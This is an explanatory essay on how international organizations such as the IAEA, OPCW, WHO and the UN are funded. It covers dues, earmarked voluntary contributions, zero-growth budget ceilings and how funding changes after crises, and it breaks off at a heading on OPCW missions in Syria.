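# Budget increases of international organizations after crises

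## How international organizations are financed and how to measure an increase

Governments set up international organizations by treaty to do jobs that no state can do well alone, such as inspecting nuclear plants or tracking epidemics. These organizations cannot levy taxes, so most of their money comes from their member governments. When a crisis exposes a gap in what an organization can do, its members sometimes increase its funding. They may raise membership dues, pay into a special fund or, if the organization is a lender, promise it credit. Some of these increases arrive within weeks, others take years, and many fade. Past increases are also relevant to the newer question of what governments would pay for after a serious accident or misuse of artificial intelligence.

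Five organizations supply most of the evidence:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and runs safeguards, the inspections and accounting checks meant to catch any diversion of nuclear material to weapons.
- The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that states obey the treaty banning those weapons.
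- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), in Montréal, sets standards for international air travel.
- The World Health Organization (WHO), in Geneva, coordinates work on public health, including the response to epidemics.
- The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in Washington, lends to countries that run short of foreign currency.

### Dues, gifts and the budget

Assessed contributions are membership dues that each state must pay according to an agreed scale. Better World Campaign's *UN Budget, Explained* (2025) calls them a reliable source of funding for core functions, which is true as long as the states with large dues pay them. Voluntary contributions are whatever a state or other donor chooses to give on top of any dues. A donor can earmark its contribution so the organization may spend it only on a named purpose, place or project.

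Most of the United Nations system's income is earmarked. Devex's *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations* reports that voluntary contributions came to $46.8 billion in 2024, or 68.4% of all income, while dues came to $13.8 billion. Donors earmarked $41.4 billion of the voluntary contributions, about 60% of total income.

The regular budget is the one members approve and finance mainly through dues. Money outside it is called extrabudgetary and is nearly always voluntary. Organizations often hold this money in trust funds, which are separate accounts for stated purposes. They rely on it to very different degrees. Dues cover €80.0 million of the OPCW's €82.9 million spending plan for 2026 (OPCW, 2025), but they made up only 16% of WHO's approved budget for 2020–2021 (WHO, 2025).

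The IAEA lies between them. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) gives total resources of €759 million for 2026, but the regular budget is only €442.1 million of that. Another €129.1 million is for technical cooperation, the agency's aid to members. The remaining €187.6 million, about a quarter of the total, is labelled "unfunded" because the agency still has to find donors for the work it would cover. That share is far higher in nuclear security, the work of keeping nuclear material from thieves and terrorists, where the regular budget covers €7.3 million of a €50.3 million programme. In May 2026 the EU (2026) complained to the IAEA's budget committee that this work still relied too heavily on extrabudgetary money.

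The source of the money also limits its use. Mayhew and Kirsten (2023), in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, explain that safeguards inspections must be paid for from the regular budget, while voluntary contributions can support research, development and training. A large trust fund therefore does not by itself pay for more inspections. Voluntary contributions can also change how countries share the cost. In 1997, the United States paid a little over a quarter of the dues for safeguards but almost 40% of all safeguards funding when voluntary contributions were included, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

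Some funds combine features of dues and voluntary contributions. ICAO's members created a Strategic Fund in 2025 with a target of CAD 10.5 million over three years. ICAO's *Budget of the Organization 2026–2027–2028* (2025) suggests a contribution for each state based on the scale for dues, but states are not required to contribute.

### How states divide the dues

Most organizations use the United Nations scale to divide their expenses among member states. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) starts from each country's gross national income, averaged over three and six years, and lowers the rate for countries with heavy debts or low income per person. No state pays less than 0.001% or more than 22% of the total, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%. For 2025–2027, the United States pays the 22% maximum, China 20.004%,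 Japan 6.930% and Germany 5.692%, which together make up more than half of the total.

Each organization then adjusts the rates because its membership differs from the UN's. OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) keeps the United States at 22% and the poorest members at 0.001%, and multiplies nearly every other member's rate by about 1.01. The resulting bills range from €800 for Belize to €17.6 million for the United States. A 5% rise in OPCW dues would cost Belize €40 and the United States about €880,000.

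The IAEA sets the US rate at 25% and lowers most other members' rates to compensate. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) also divides the dues into €172.4 million for safeguards and €266.6 million for everything else. Thirty-two members, most of them rich, pay extra towards safeguards to cover a discount that now applies only to the least developed countries. An increase in the safeguards budget therefore falls slightly more on wealthy states than an increase in the rest of the budget.

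### Who decides, and why it takes so long

Dues rise only when several bodies agree in turn. The secretariat (the organization's permanent staff) drafts a budget, a smaller board or council of member states negotiates over it and recommends a figure, and an assembly of all the members votes. Governments then have to get the money approved, usually by their legislatures. The United States, for instance, pays its dues to the UN, its agencies and the OPCW from a single budget account, Contributions to International Organizations, which Congress has to fund, according to the Better World Campaign.

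The IAEA's Director General submits a draft budget in the first quarter of the year before the money is due. A committee considers it in early May, the Board of Governors in June and the General Conference in September. Under the IAEA's Statute, both the Board and the Conference must approve the amount by a two-thirds majority, and the Conference can send the budget back. States must pay within 30 days of receiving the bill or by 1 January, whichever is later.

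The IAEA's 2027 budget shows how long the process takes. The G77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, was responding to the draft by 6 February 2026. The committee met on 4 and 5 May, and SNETP's *70th IAEA General Conference* lists the Conference for 14 to 18 September. The new dues are payable on 1 January 2027, almost eleven months after the G77's statement, even though the budget contains no increase.

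If a nuclear emergency struck in October 2026, just after the Conference, members following the ordinary calendar would negotiate a response in the first half of 2027, vote on it that September and owe the money in January 2028, about fifteen months after the emergency. Payment could take even longer if a national legislature had already settled its own budget.

The members can raise the budget outside the regular budget calendar if they want to. After the 2022 General Conference had approved a 1.7% adjustment for 2023, inflation jumped, and the Director General asked for 11.6% in total. Mayhew and Kirsten recount that a special session of the whole membership agreed to 6.6%.

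The length of the budget cycle also affects how soon an organization can raise dues after a shock. The UN's regular budget runs for one year, and the General Assembly approved the $3.45 billion for 2026 on 30 December 2025, as Mishra reported in *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025). The OPCW and WHO budget for two years at a time. The IAEA plans for two years but approves the money annually, and ICAO's assembly approves three years at a time. If a shock came soon after an ICAO vote, ICAO could wait nearly three years for its next ordinary chance to raise dues.

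Voluntary contributions don't go through most of this process. A ministry that has the money can sign an agreement with the secretariat without an assembly voting on the amount.

### Measuring an increase

Announcements after a crisis mix promises with payments and one-off gifts with permanent income. Five measures make the cases comparable:

- Decision lag is the time from the shock to the funding decision, such as a budget vote or a signed agreement.
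- Cash lag is the time from the shock to the first money received. A small early gift can make a slow response look quick, so this figure means little without the amount.
- Relative size is the added money per year divided by the annual budget before the crisis.
- Assessed share is the part of the added money that comes from dues.
- Survival is the part of the first year's increase that remains five years after the decision, once inflation is taken out.

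The percentage increase depends on which total it is measured against. When dues supply 16% of a budget, as they did at WHO in 2020–2021, a 20% rise in dues adds about 3% to the whole budget. In May 2025 WHO announced a "20% funding increase", but the 20% was the rise in dues. In the same decision, members approved a budget of $4.2 billion instead of the $5.3 billion first planned.

Inflation matters just as much. Nominal growth is the change in the figure on the page, and real growth is the change in what the money buys:

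real growth = (1 + nominal growth) ÷ (1 + inflation) − 1

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, the same as in 2025. This is zero nominal growth, which means the budget does not rise with prices. The secretariat had proposed zero real growth, which would have added 3.8% a year for prices and salaries. Dropping this adjustment gives the agency €51.0 million less over two years, about €17 million in the first and €34 million in the second, because the second year lacks both years' increases. ICAO's budget for 2026–2028 is 5.3% larger than the previous one in nominal terms, but ICAO counts a real reduction of 6.2% because of inflation and a smaller transfer from reserves.

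Dues are usually the more durable kind of funding, but an increase in dues can be temporary. ICAO's new budget includes a one-time rise in dues of CAD 18.9 million. The members agreed in advance to leave it out of the baseline for 2029–2031, so none of the increase is expected to last.

The IMF needs separate treatment. Global Policy Forum's *Financing of the UN Programmes, Funds and Specialized Agencies* notes that its funding and governance lie outside the UN system. Each member pays a quota, a permanent capital subscription that also sets most of the member's voting power, and some members promise further credit. The IMF lends this money to countries in trouble and expects repayment. Its operating budget, which covers salaries and offices, is tiny by comparison. A government's credit line to the IMF is a loan that the Fund may never draw, whereas the same sum given to WHO is not returned.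 New IMF money is therefore best compared with what the Fund could lend before the crisis.

### A worked example

A hypothetical agency has an annual budget of $100 million, all from dues. A crisis strikes on 1 March of Year 0. On 1 June, donors sign a trust-fund agreement for $20 million, to be spent evenly over Years 1 and 2, and the first payment arrives on 1 September. Also on 1 September, the assembly votes to raise dues by 5% from Year 1, and the members pay on time on 1 January. The agency's press office adds the $20 million trust fund to the $5 million increase in dues and announces that the budget has risen by 25%.

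| Measure | Trust fund | Rise in dues | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision lag | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months to the first decision |
| Cash lag | 6 months | 10 months | 6 months to the first money |
| Added money per year, Years 1 and 2 | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| Relative size, Years 1 and 2 | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Assessed share | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Survival in Year 5, if the budget keeps up with prices | 0% | 100% | 33% |

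The agency has $115 million to spend in each of Years 1 and 2 and $105 million a year after that, so it never has $125 million in a single year. When the trust-fund money ends, anyone hired with it must be paid from another source or leave. Even in Years 1 and 2, the agency's ordinary work gets only 5% more, because the donors have restricted the rest to the trust fund's purpose.

The $25 million headline figure also understates how much the dues contribute. They account for only $5 million of it, but they come in every year. By the end of Year 4 they total as much as the trust fund, and over five years they provide $25 million of the $45 million added.

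All of this assumes that the budget keeps up with prices after the rise. If the members freeze dues at $105 million while prices climb 3% a year, the dues buy less in Year 2 than they did before the crisis, and only the trust fund keeps the agency's total spending power above its old level. By Year 5 the trust fund is gone, and the agency's budget buys what about $91 million bought in Year 0, which is less than the pre-crisis budget of $100 million. If the members had instead frozen dues at $100 million, the budget would by then be worth about $86 million.

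## Zero-growth budget rules and how they hold through a crisis

Budget freezes like the one in the worked example are common. Since the 1980s, the governments that pay most of the dues have tried to stop regular budgets from growing, and a freeze is often in place when a crisis begins. To pay for its response, the organization then has to cut other work, get an exception from its members or find money outside the regular budget.

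### How a ceiling works

Zero nominal growth freezes the budget figure, while zero real growth lets it rise with prices and salaries. If inflation runs at 3% a year, an organization held to zero nominal growth for ten years keeps about 74% of its original purchasing power (1 ÷ 1.03¹⁰).

| Budget of $100 million, 3% inflation | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero nominal growth: budget | $100.0 million | $100.0 million | $100.0 million |
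| Zero nominal growth: value in starting prices | $97.1 million | $86.3 million | $74.4 million |
| Zero real growth: budget | $103.0 million | $115.9 million | $134.4 million |
| Zero real growth: value in starting prices | $100.0 million | $100.0 million | $100.0 million |

After ten years of zero nominal growth, the organization needs a 34% budget increase to regain its original purchasing power. If members granted that increase after a crisis, it would look like a dramatic response, but the organization could do no more than it did a decade earlier.

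To calculate the price adjustment, the secretariat estimates what this year's programme will cost next year. Suppose salaries make up 70% of an agency's spending and will rise by 4%, while everything else will cost 2% more. The adjustment is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 2% = 3.4%, so a $100 million budget becomes $103.4 million. Members can accept all of the adjustment, part of it or none.

An agency can appear to break a zero-real-growth rule when its own costs rise faster than general prices. GAO found that the IAEA's regular safeguards budget grew by an average of 2.28% a year in real terms from 1989 to 1997, when the agency was supposedly under zero real growth. But GAO counted pay rises above general inflation as real growth, while the zero-growth ceiling allowed for them. The ceiling also applied to the regular budget as a whole, so one programme could grow if others shrank.

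An agency that takes on a new mandate under a budget ceiling must cut something else. Suppose members give the $100 million agency a new task that costs $5 million, in a year when the cost of its existing work rises to $103 million. Under zero real growth, it has $98 million left for that work and must cut it by about 5%. Under zero nominal growth, it has $95 million left and must cut it by about 8%. If the agency has legal duties it can't reduce, all the cuts fall on its other programmes.

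The body that creates a mandate may also have no control over its funding. The UN's Human Rights Council can order an investigation, but the Fifth Committee, where all UN members negotiate the budget, must agree to fund it. In December 2025 Russia and several other states proposed giving no money to a group of the Council's mandates, including its inquiry on Ukraine. The committee rejected the proposal by 85 votes to 14, with 48 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*.

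### The Geneva Group and the spread of the policy

Zero growth is mostly a negotiating position of the large donors, and no clause of the IAEA's Statute requires it. The donors coordinate through the Geneva Group, an informal association that the United States and the United Kingdom founded in 1964, when UN membership was growing quickly. A full member must pay more than 1% of the UN's regular budget. The group had 14 members in 1998 and now has 17 active ones. Its branches in cities such as Vienna and Rome often get briefings on budget documents before their formal release, so they can press for a lower figure before the wider negotiation starts.

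Fourteen countries could not outvote the rest of the IAEA, which had 127 members in 1998. Their influence comes from the money they provide and from the habit of adopting budgets by consensus, which makes it hard to override a reluctant payer. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) is an extreme case. Any one of its 57 states can block its budget, and it had no approved budget from 2021 until March 2026, as Kantaria (2026) explains in *Consensus or Collapse?*. During that time it relied on monthly emergency budgets.

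The donors had seen budgets grow rapidly in the 1970s. The budget of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, rose by 35% in 1979–80, to more than three times its 1971–72 level, according to GAO's *UNESCO Programming and Budgeting Need Greater U.S. Attention*. UNESCO had planned for growth of only 6% every two years. Inflation, currency losses and administrative costs accounted for much of the rest, so a rule of zero real growth would still have allowed much of the increase.

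In 1981 GAO urged the State Department to work out a common strategy with other large contributors to slow the growth of the UN budget. From that year the United States called for zero net programme growth and for organizations to absorb a significant part of their unavoidable cost increases, which was stricter than zero real growth. GAO's *U.S. Participation in U.N. Program Budgets* (1984) credits the campaign with helping to slow programme growth in most UN agencies' budgets for 1984–85.

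Washington also began paying its dues later in the year, partly to press for restraint. In *Delaying U.S. Payments To International Organizations May Not Be The Best Means* (1983), GAO doubted that this would limit budgets much and reported that other Geneva Group members disliked it. They found it easier to support an agreed ceiling. The IAEA's members generally held its regular budget to zero real growth from 1985, and they kept the policy after Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered in 1991.

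The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), in Rome, had an even tighter limit. Its members adopted three successive two-year budgets with zero nominal growth between 1996 and 2001, then allowed a minimal increase, at zero real growth, for 2002–2003. *Specialized Agencies and Other Bodies*, a chapter of a US government report on the UN in 2003, explains that inflation and a steep fall in the dollar then made another nominal freeze impossible. The members approved $749 million for 2004–2005, and the annual US bill rose from $72.5 million to about $83.3 million. They also agreed to collect dues partly in euros to protect the budget from further exchange-rate swings. Because rising costs forced the increase, the larger budget does not by itself mean that FAO could do more.

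### The argument over exceptions

For donors, a budget ceiling compensates for having few votes relative to what they pay. A state that pays almost nothing towards a new programme has little reason to vote against it. In the mid-1980s, the Heritage Foundation complained in *The United Nations Is Not Exempt from Budget Belt Tightening* that six countries paid over 65% of the UN budget, while the more than 100 countries that made up the voting majority paid less than 9%.

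Donors also hope that a fixed total will force organizations to choose between programmes. GAO found in 1984 that budget documents did not clearly show whom programmes were for or what results to expect, which made it hard for governments to identify weak programmes. A limit on the total is crude, but a government can enforce it without knowing much about the programmes. It works less well if the secretariat won't set priorities. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1993), the State Department had pressed the IAEA to rank its activities, but the Director General was unwilling.

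The donors also worry that one exception will lead to more. In 1998, after GAO recommended that the State Department reconsider zero real growth for the IAEA, State agreed to the review but raised objections. According to GAO, State argued that relaxing the policy for the IAEA might weaken the US position in other organizations, because the United States had helped found the Geneva Group and strongly supported its ceiling. State also said that some in Congress wanted to cap total spending on dues, in which case more money for the IAEA would mean seeking cuts elsewhere. It added that members would expect a matching increase in other parts of the IAEA's budget, which would double the cost.

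The cap matters even if no other organization asks for an exception. Suppose the IAEA's budget rises by $20 million and the United States pays 25% of the increase, or $5 million. To save $5 million at another organization where it also pays 25%, the United States has to get that organization's budget cut by $20 million. Every other member of that organization then gets a smaller programme because of an emergency in a different field.

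There is less evidence that exceptions set a precedent. In 2003 the United States led the effort to increase the IAEA's safeguards budget, and FAO's budget also increased that year. Inflation and changes in the dollar's value are enough to explain FAO's increase, so it need not be the spread of exceptions that the State Department had feared.

Secretariats respond that a budget ceiling hides cuts. In June 1998, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, told its board that efficiency savings were nearly exhausted. He warned that adding new activities under zero real growth would require programme cuts, as would keeping existing ones under zero nominal growth (ElBaradei 1998, *IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). The proposed regular budget for 1999 was $219.3 million, slightly down in real terms. To carry out its programme, the agency also needed about $35 million in voluntary extrabudgetary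 contributions, equal to 16% of the regular budget.

*Budget Battles at the UN* (2025), a report by the human rights group ISHR, argues that zero growth hinders human rights funding. It describes the UN's human rights office as historically underfunded and reliant on voluntary donations.

The case for budget discipline is reasonable in ordinary years, when an organization can plan which work to drop, but much weaker when a crisis adds unplanned work and the existing work must continue. Donors seem to have accepted this in practice. In 1998 US officials were prepared to give the IAEA more voluntary money for its new safeguards system, provided Congress supplied it, while the State Department worried about letting the regular budget grow. This suggests that Washington cared less about the total bill than about controlling it and avoiding a permanent rise in dues.

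### Ways around a ceiling

Members can raise spending without formally giving up the ceiling, for example by classifying a new cost as unavoidable so that it counts as part of the permitted adjustment. In 1993 GAO recommended treating the cost of additional safeguards obligations this way. The IAEA has to inspect material that comes under its agreements, so the cost could reasonably be called unavoidable. The State Department proposed this to the agency, but the IAEA's board had not accepted it when GAO followed up.

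An organization can also spend money left over from earlier years. GAO wanted the IAEA's members to let the agency use its year-end cash surpluses for its programmes. The US State Department preferred to decide case by case, which GAO thought reasonable. A surplus can pay for equipment or a short mission, but it's a poor way to pay permanent inspectors because there may be no surplus the following year.

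For 75 years, the UN had to credit unspent money to its members, even if it was unspent only because governments had never paid it. The General Assembly overhauled this rule on 30 June 2026, according to *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (Global Issues, 2026). For a four-year trial, the UN will return only money that it holds. *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the UN would otherwise have returned $420 million in January 2027, about an eighth of the 2026 regular budget. The change protects the UN's cash but doesn't raise the approved budget.

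Special appropriations give more flexibility because members can approve money for a particular need, often in a separate account, without changing the ceiling on the main budget. While the Fifth Committee was cutting the UN's 2026 budget, it backed a special account for the new UN Support Office in Haiti, with authority to commit up to $271.3 million over nine months. That is almost 8% of the regular budget for the whole year. Governments that insist on austerity can evidently still agree on a large sum for a specific emergency.

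The easiest way around a zero-growth ceiling is to move work to voluntary funds, which the ceiling does not cover. While the IAEA's regular safeguards budget grew by 2.28% a year, extrabudgetary contributions to safeguards grew by 10.2%. For 1999 the agency counted on $15.2 million of extrabudgetary money to upgrade and replace safeguards equipment. ElBaradei suggested a dedicated fund for arms control verification and the security of nuclear material, so that money would be available before governments assigned the agency new tasks.

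### Cuts to the UN and other organizations in 2025 and 2026

Zero growth has recently become a fairly good outcome for an international organization. The UN's regular budget shrank under UN80, a reform programme that Secretary-General António Guterres launched in 2025. Guterres said in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Fifth Committee on the revised estimates* that he had prepared most of his first draft for 2026 before the reform began. That draft came to $3.715 billion, almost the same as the 2025 budget. He then proposed cutting $577 million (15%) and 2,681 posts (19%).

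The General Assembly settled on $3.45 billion. This was roughly $200 million above the revised proposal but $270 million below the 2025 budget, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. That is a nominal cut of about 7%, or about 10% in real terms if the UN's costs rise by 3%. The UN abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January 2026.

The US delegate welcomed a saving of $570 million, more than twice the $270 million cut in the regular budget. At its 22% assessment rate, the US share of that cut is about $59 million.

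In July 2026 the Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, 10% less than the year before (Navarro, *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, 2026). For 2027 Guterres has proposed cutting the regular budget by another $40.8 million, or 1.2% (Global Issues, *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says*, 2026). His proposal already includes the adjustment for costs, which the UN used to make separately later in the year. If costs again rise by 3%, the 2027 budget will buy about 4% less than the 2026 one.

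Organizations besides the UN and the IAEA face similar pressure. MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organizations, found that 24 of the 31 it looked at had announced expected funding cuts. These ranged from 8% at UNESCO to 60% at UNAIDS, the UN's HIV programme.

The United States is now asking for reforms as well as a budget ceiling. It has offered to pay a significant portion of the 2026 dues it already owes to the UN's regular budget if Guterres carries out nine of them, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2026). A House Appropriations Committee spending plan would cut a further $2.69 billion, a significant share of it from US contributions to the UN.

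## Why crisis money usually comes as earmarked voluntary contributions

A trust fund lets governments respond to a crisis without a vote on the regular budget. Suppose several governments want an agency to spend $10 million on monitoring radiation after a nuclear accident. To raise the money through dues, they have to persuade the other members, including some that see no need for the work or oppose it. A trust fund needs only the secretariat's agreement, so willing states can pay at once, states that object don't have to contribute, and the regular budget stays under its ceiling. The donors also decide what the money is for and when the funding ends.

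Opponents still have some power over work funded by voluntary contributions, because the organization needs a mandate for it and members may have to vote on that mandate. But a government will often tolerate a programme that it would refuse to pay for. Donors used voluntary contributions to fund the OPCW's missions in Syria and the aviation security audits that ICAO began in 2002. Standing funds for health emergencies can save even more time, because donors pay into them before the emergency.

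A voluntary contribution costs the donor more at first than an increase in dues. A state that owes 22% of the dues contributes $2.2 million to a $10 million increase, and the other members pay the rest. If it alone provides the money through a trust fund, it pays the full $10 million. But the increase in dues recurs every year, so the state's share also reaches $10 million after about four and a half years. A government that expects the need to pass, or fears that the increase will become permanent, may therefore find a single gift cheaper.

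An unearmarked gift arrives just as fast as an earmarked one, and it also obliges nobody else to pay and leaves the ceiling unchanged. Yet only $5.3 billion, or about 11%, of the voluntary money that donors gave the UN system in 2024 came without conditions, according to Devex. Speed can explain why crisis money is voluntary, but most of the research suggests that donors attach conditions because they want control.

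### Why donors want control

In *Financing the United Nations*, Bayram and Graham (2017) combined two experiments with a case study of US funding of the UN from 1945 to the 1980s. They found that a state is more likely to give voluntarily when it disagrees with the governing coalition (the members whose views prevail) about what the organization should do or can afford, and more likely to pay through dues when it agrees. Disagreement about policy was particularly important in explaining the recent growth of earmarking. The case study ends before most of that growth, so it is weaker evidence about today's donors than about earlier ones.

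Voting rules also affect whether donors earmark. In *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design*, Graham and Serdaru looked at international funds for climate projects. Funds linked to development banks use weighted voting, which gives large contributors more say. In funds within the UN system, where equal votes are the norm, wealthy states instead sought rules that let them earmark, as a substitute for votes. Large donors to the IAEA, the OPCW, ICAO and WHO have the same motive, because these organizations give each member one vote. Large contributors to the IMF have less need to earmark, because their quotas already give them votes.

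The UN did not originally rely on earmarked voluntary contributions. Its Charter requires members to pay the organization's expenses in shares set by the General Assembly. But *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations* (Linnér and Reinsberg, 2026) explains that the Charter created no single budget and that the financing system grew through political compromise. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) prohibited earmarking until 1967.

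In *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations*, Graham argues that the UN's funding rules were loosened by governments that wanted it to do more, not by hostile governments trying to rein it in. Supportive governments had reason to offer donors flexibility and control, since this could bring in money that dues would not. Graham bases this argument on a case study of the rules at the UN's economic development bodies over time.

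The looser rules also changed who controls the programmes. Members decide together what a programme funded by dues will do, whereas a donor that earmarks its gift settles much of that directly with the secretariat. Graham (2015), in *Money and multilateralism*, describes the result as an "increasingly bilateral" United Nations.

Domestic politics also pushes governments toward earmarking. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, note that parliaments and auditors increasingly want to know what public money achieved. Core funding, which the organization can spend as it sees fit, goes into a common pool where nobody can trace one country's share. A donor to a named fund can point to that fund's results and claim credit for them.

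### How much of the money is earmarked

The earmarked share of the UN system's revenue has barely changed in recent years. It was 58% in 2019 (Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation, *The way in which the UN is financed*), 61% in 2021 (Graham, 2024, *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*) and about 60% in 2024. The share varies considerably between agencies. It is 97% for the World Food Programme (WFP), 87% for the children's agency UNICEF and 65% for UN Women, according to Global Observatory's *Why UN Financing Matters For Effective Multilateralism* (2024).

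The UN's development and humanitarian work relies more on earmarked money than the UN system as a whole does. Core contributions, which here include dues, supplied 18.8% of the money for this work in 2023, according to the United Nations' *Key Messages from the 2025 Report on Funding* (2025). Earmarked contributions had grown by 44% in real terms since 2015, while core contributions had grown by 13%.

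The yearly figures also show what happens in a crisis. Contributions for this work rose by 17% in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the United Nations (2024) reported that the core share fell from 20.9% to 16.5%. Applying the core shares to the totals gives these approximate amounts:

| Year | Total | Core share | Core | Earmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $46.6 billion | 20.9% | $9.7 billion | $36.8 billion |
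| 2022 | $54.5 billion | 16.5% | $9.0 billion | $45.5 billion |
| 2023 | $45.6 billion | 18.8% | $8.6 billion | $37.0 billion |

Earmarked money rose by about $8.7 billion in the crisis year, and nearly all of the increase was gone a year later. Core money fell in both years. Even the loosely earmarked funds that UN agencies share received 4% less in 2022, although total funding rose.

Ukraine accounts for only part of the 2022 peak. The OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system*, which measures disbursements in constant prices, also places most of the decline later. It reports that funding for the UN's development system fell by 2.8% in 2023 and 9.8% in 2024, when money for Ukraine fell by 19%. By either measure, much of the increase was short-lived.

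### What earmarking costs

Earmarked contributions run out, so an agency has reason to hire on short contracts, and it may then lose people soon after they have learned the job. Its staff also have to spend time finding the next donor and reporting to the current one.

Heinzel and colleagues tried to measure these burdens. They collected data on 7,571 projects that five development lenders approved between 1990 and 2020: the World Bank, the African, Asian and Caribbean development banks, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD). They compared projects that had some earmarked money with projects that had none, adjusting for country, sector and year.

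At the World Bank, evaluators rate the bank's own work on each project from 1 to 6. Earmarked projects scored 0.06 points lower on average, only about 1% of the scale's range. The result did not hold for ratings of what the projects achieved. Of the five lenders, only the World Bank and the African Development Bank showed a statistically significant drop in performance. The Caribbean bank had only 14 projects in the sample, too few to show whether earmarking affected performance.

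Earmarking had a much larger effect on costs. Using data on up to 3,093 World Bank projects, Heinzel and colleagues estimated that earmarked projects cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise as comparable core-funded ones. If the bank would normally spend $200,000 supervising a $10 million project, earmarking would add about $100,000, or about 1% of the project's value.

Earmarked projects might do badly because donors choose pet projects that would do badly however the bank paid for them. Heinzel and colleagues addressed this with an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how likely a project is to have earmarked money but should not otherwise affect its performance. Their instrument was the share of earmarked projects among loans of the same type approved in the same year. Since some types of loan perform better than others, they also adjusted for the performance of the bank's other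 projects of that type. The results still suggested that earmarking worsens performance. The method assumes that loan type has no remaining influence of its own, which nobody can fully prove.

These estimates come from development projects and may not apply to an emergency mission or an inspection agency. They also leave out problems that affect a whole organization. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024) address these in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, arguing that earmarked money distorts an organization's priorities.

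Work that few donors want to sponsor can be underfunded. The UN's resident coordinators, who lead its team in each country, are an example. Their system received $236.1 million of the $281.8 million it needed in 2025, with voluntary contributions at their lowest level, according to UNSDG's *Report of the Chair of the United Nations Sustainable Development Group* (2026). The General Assembly has authorized $53 million from dues to support the system, according to the UN Development Coordination Office's *RC funding and moving forward*. The office also reports that the number of international peace and development advisers sent to countries fell by half in 2025.

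Critics also object that earmarking makes organizations depend on a few donors, but dues are at least as concentrated. Three governments gave 38% of all voluntary funding in 2022, according to Global Observatory, while the three largest payers owe almost 49% of the dues for the UN's regular budget. Voluntary contributions are easier to stop, however. A government that withholds its dues runs up arrears and may lose its vote, while a donor that ends its voluntary contributions owes nothing.

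Voluntary funding can leave an agency heavily dependent on one donor. The United States provided $4.4 billion of WFP's $10.4 billion income in 2024. The next year, the US government effectively closed USAID, its foreign aid agency, which caused the largest reductions in voluntary funding to the UN, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Cut to the Quick* (2026). Many other major donors had already made cuts or soon followed. Earmarking makes such losses harder to absorb, because an agency can't freely move its remaining money to the programmes that lost funding. MOPAN warns that this leaves WFP, UNDP and the UN's refugee agency especially vulnerable.

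### Whether the money would exist without earmarking

Donors argue that earmarking gets things done when they are needed. If donors would otherwise give nothing, slightly worse projects and higher supervision costs are worth accepting.

The long-run figures give this defence some support. Core funding of development organizations has stayed largely stable since 1990, while earmarked funding has grown from almost nothing to about half of the total. Heinzel and colleagues cite *What determines earmarked funding to international development organizations?* (Eichenauer and Reinsberg 2017) for this growth, and conclude that earmarked money has mainly supplemented core funding. But they leave open whether donors would have let core funding grow if earmarking had been impossible.

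During the Ukraine crisis in 2022, core money fell by about $0.7 billion while earmarked money rose by $8.7 billion. Even if donors moved the whole $0.7 billion into earmarked crisis work, that would account for less than a tenth of the increase. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that core money would otherwise have stayed level. But core money had grown slowly since 2015, so donors probably would not have added anything close to $8.7 billion to it in a single year. Some of the increase may still have come from aid that governments would otherwise have spent themselves, and that part would have added to the UN's budget without increasing total aid.

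Earmarked contributions then fell by about $8.5 billion in 2023. Donors did not shift the savings into core funding, which also fell, by 5%. This is weaker evidence, because a government that thinks an emergency has eased may want to spend less overall.

Governments have also tried to shift money from earmarked to core funding by agreement, evidently without much success. In the funding compact, they promised the UN's development system a larger share of core money, but the Secretary-General has since acknowledged that the compact has not had the desired effect on how governments allocate their funding (United Nations, 2025). UNDP's *Funding Compendium 2025* reports that earmarked contributions to the agency rose by 6% to $4.6 billion in 2025, while its more flexible thematic funds shrank to $115 million.

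No large organization has shown what would happen if it turned down earmarked money. The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026) urges the next Secretary-General to refuse funding conditions that prevent the UN from carrying out agreed mandates. Donors' reactions to such a refusal would be far better evidence than their past giving.

The case for relying on voluntary contributions is strong in the first year of a crisis, since higher dues would rarely arrive in time. It is much weaker for work that continues for a decade, because by then members have voted on several regular budgets and could have moved the work into any of them. If a programme still depends on voluntary contributions at that point, it is because members prefer to fund it that way.

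Some governments give without conditions, and Sweden and Belgium have policies that limit earmarking as much as possible. IFAD's members can increase their core contributions more freely because no burden-sharing norm ties each country to a set share. IFAD was the only one of the five lenders whose earmarked projects did not score lower than its core-funded ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Heinzel and colleagues think the flexible core funding probably explains this. If they are right, an organization could get money quickly from willing states without letting each of them dictate how to spend it.

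## OPCW missions in Syria and the trust funds that paid for them

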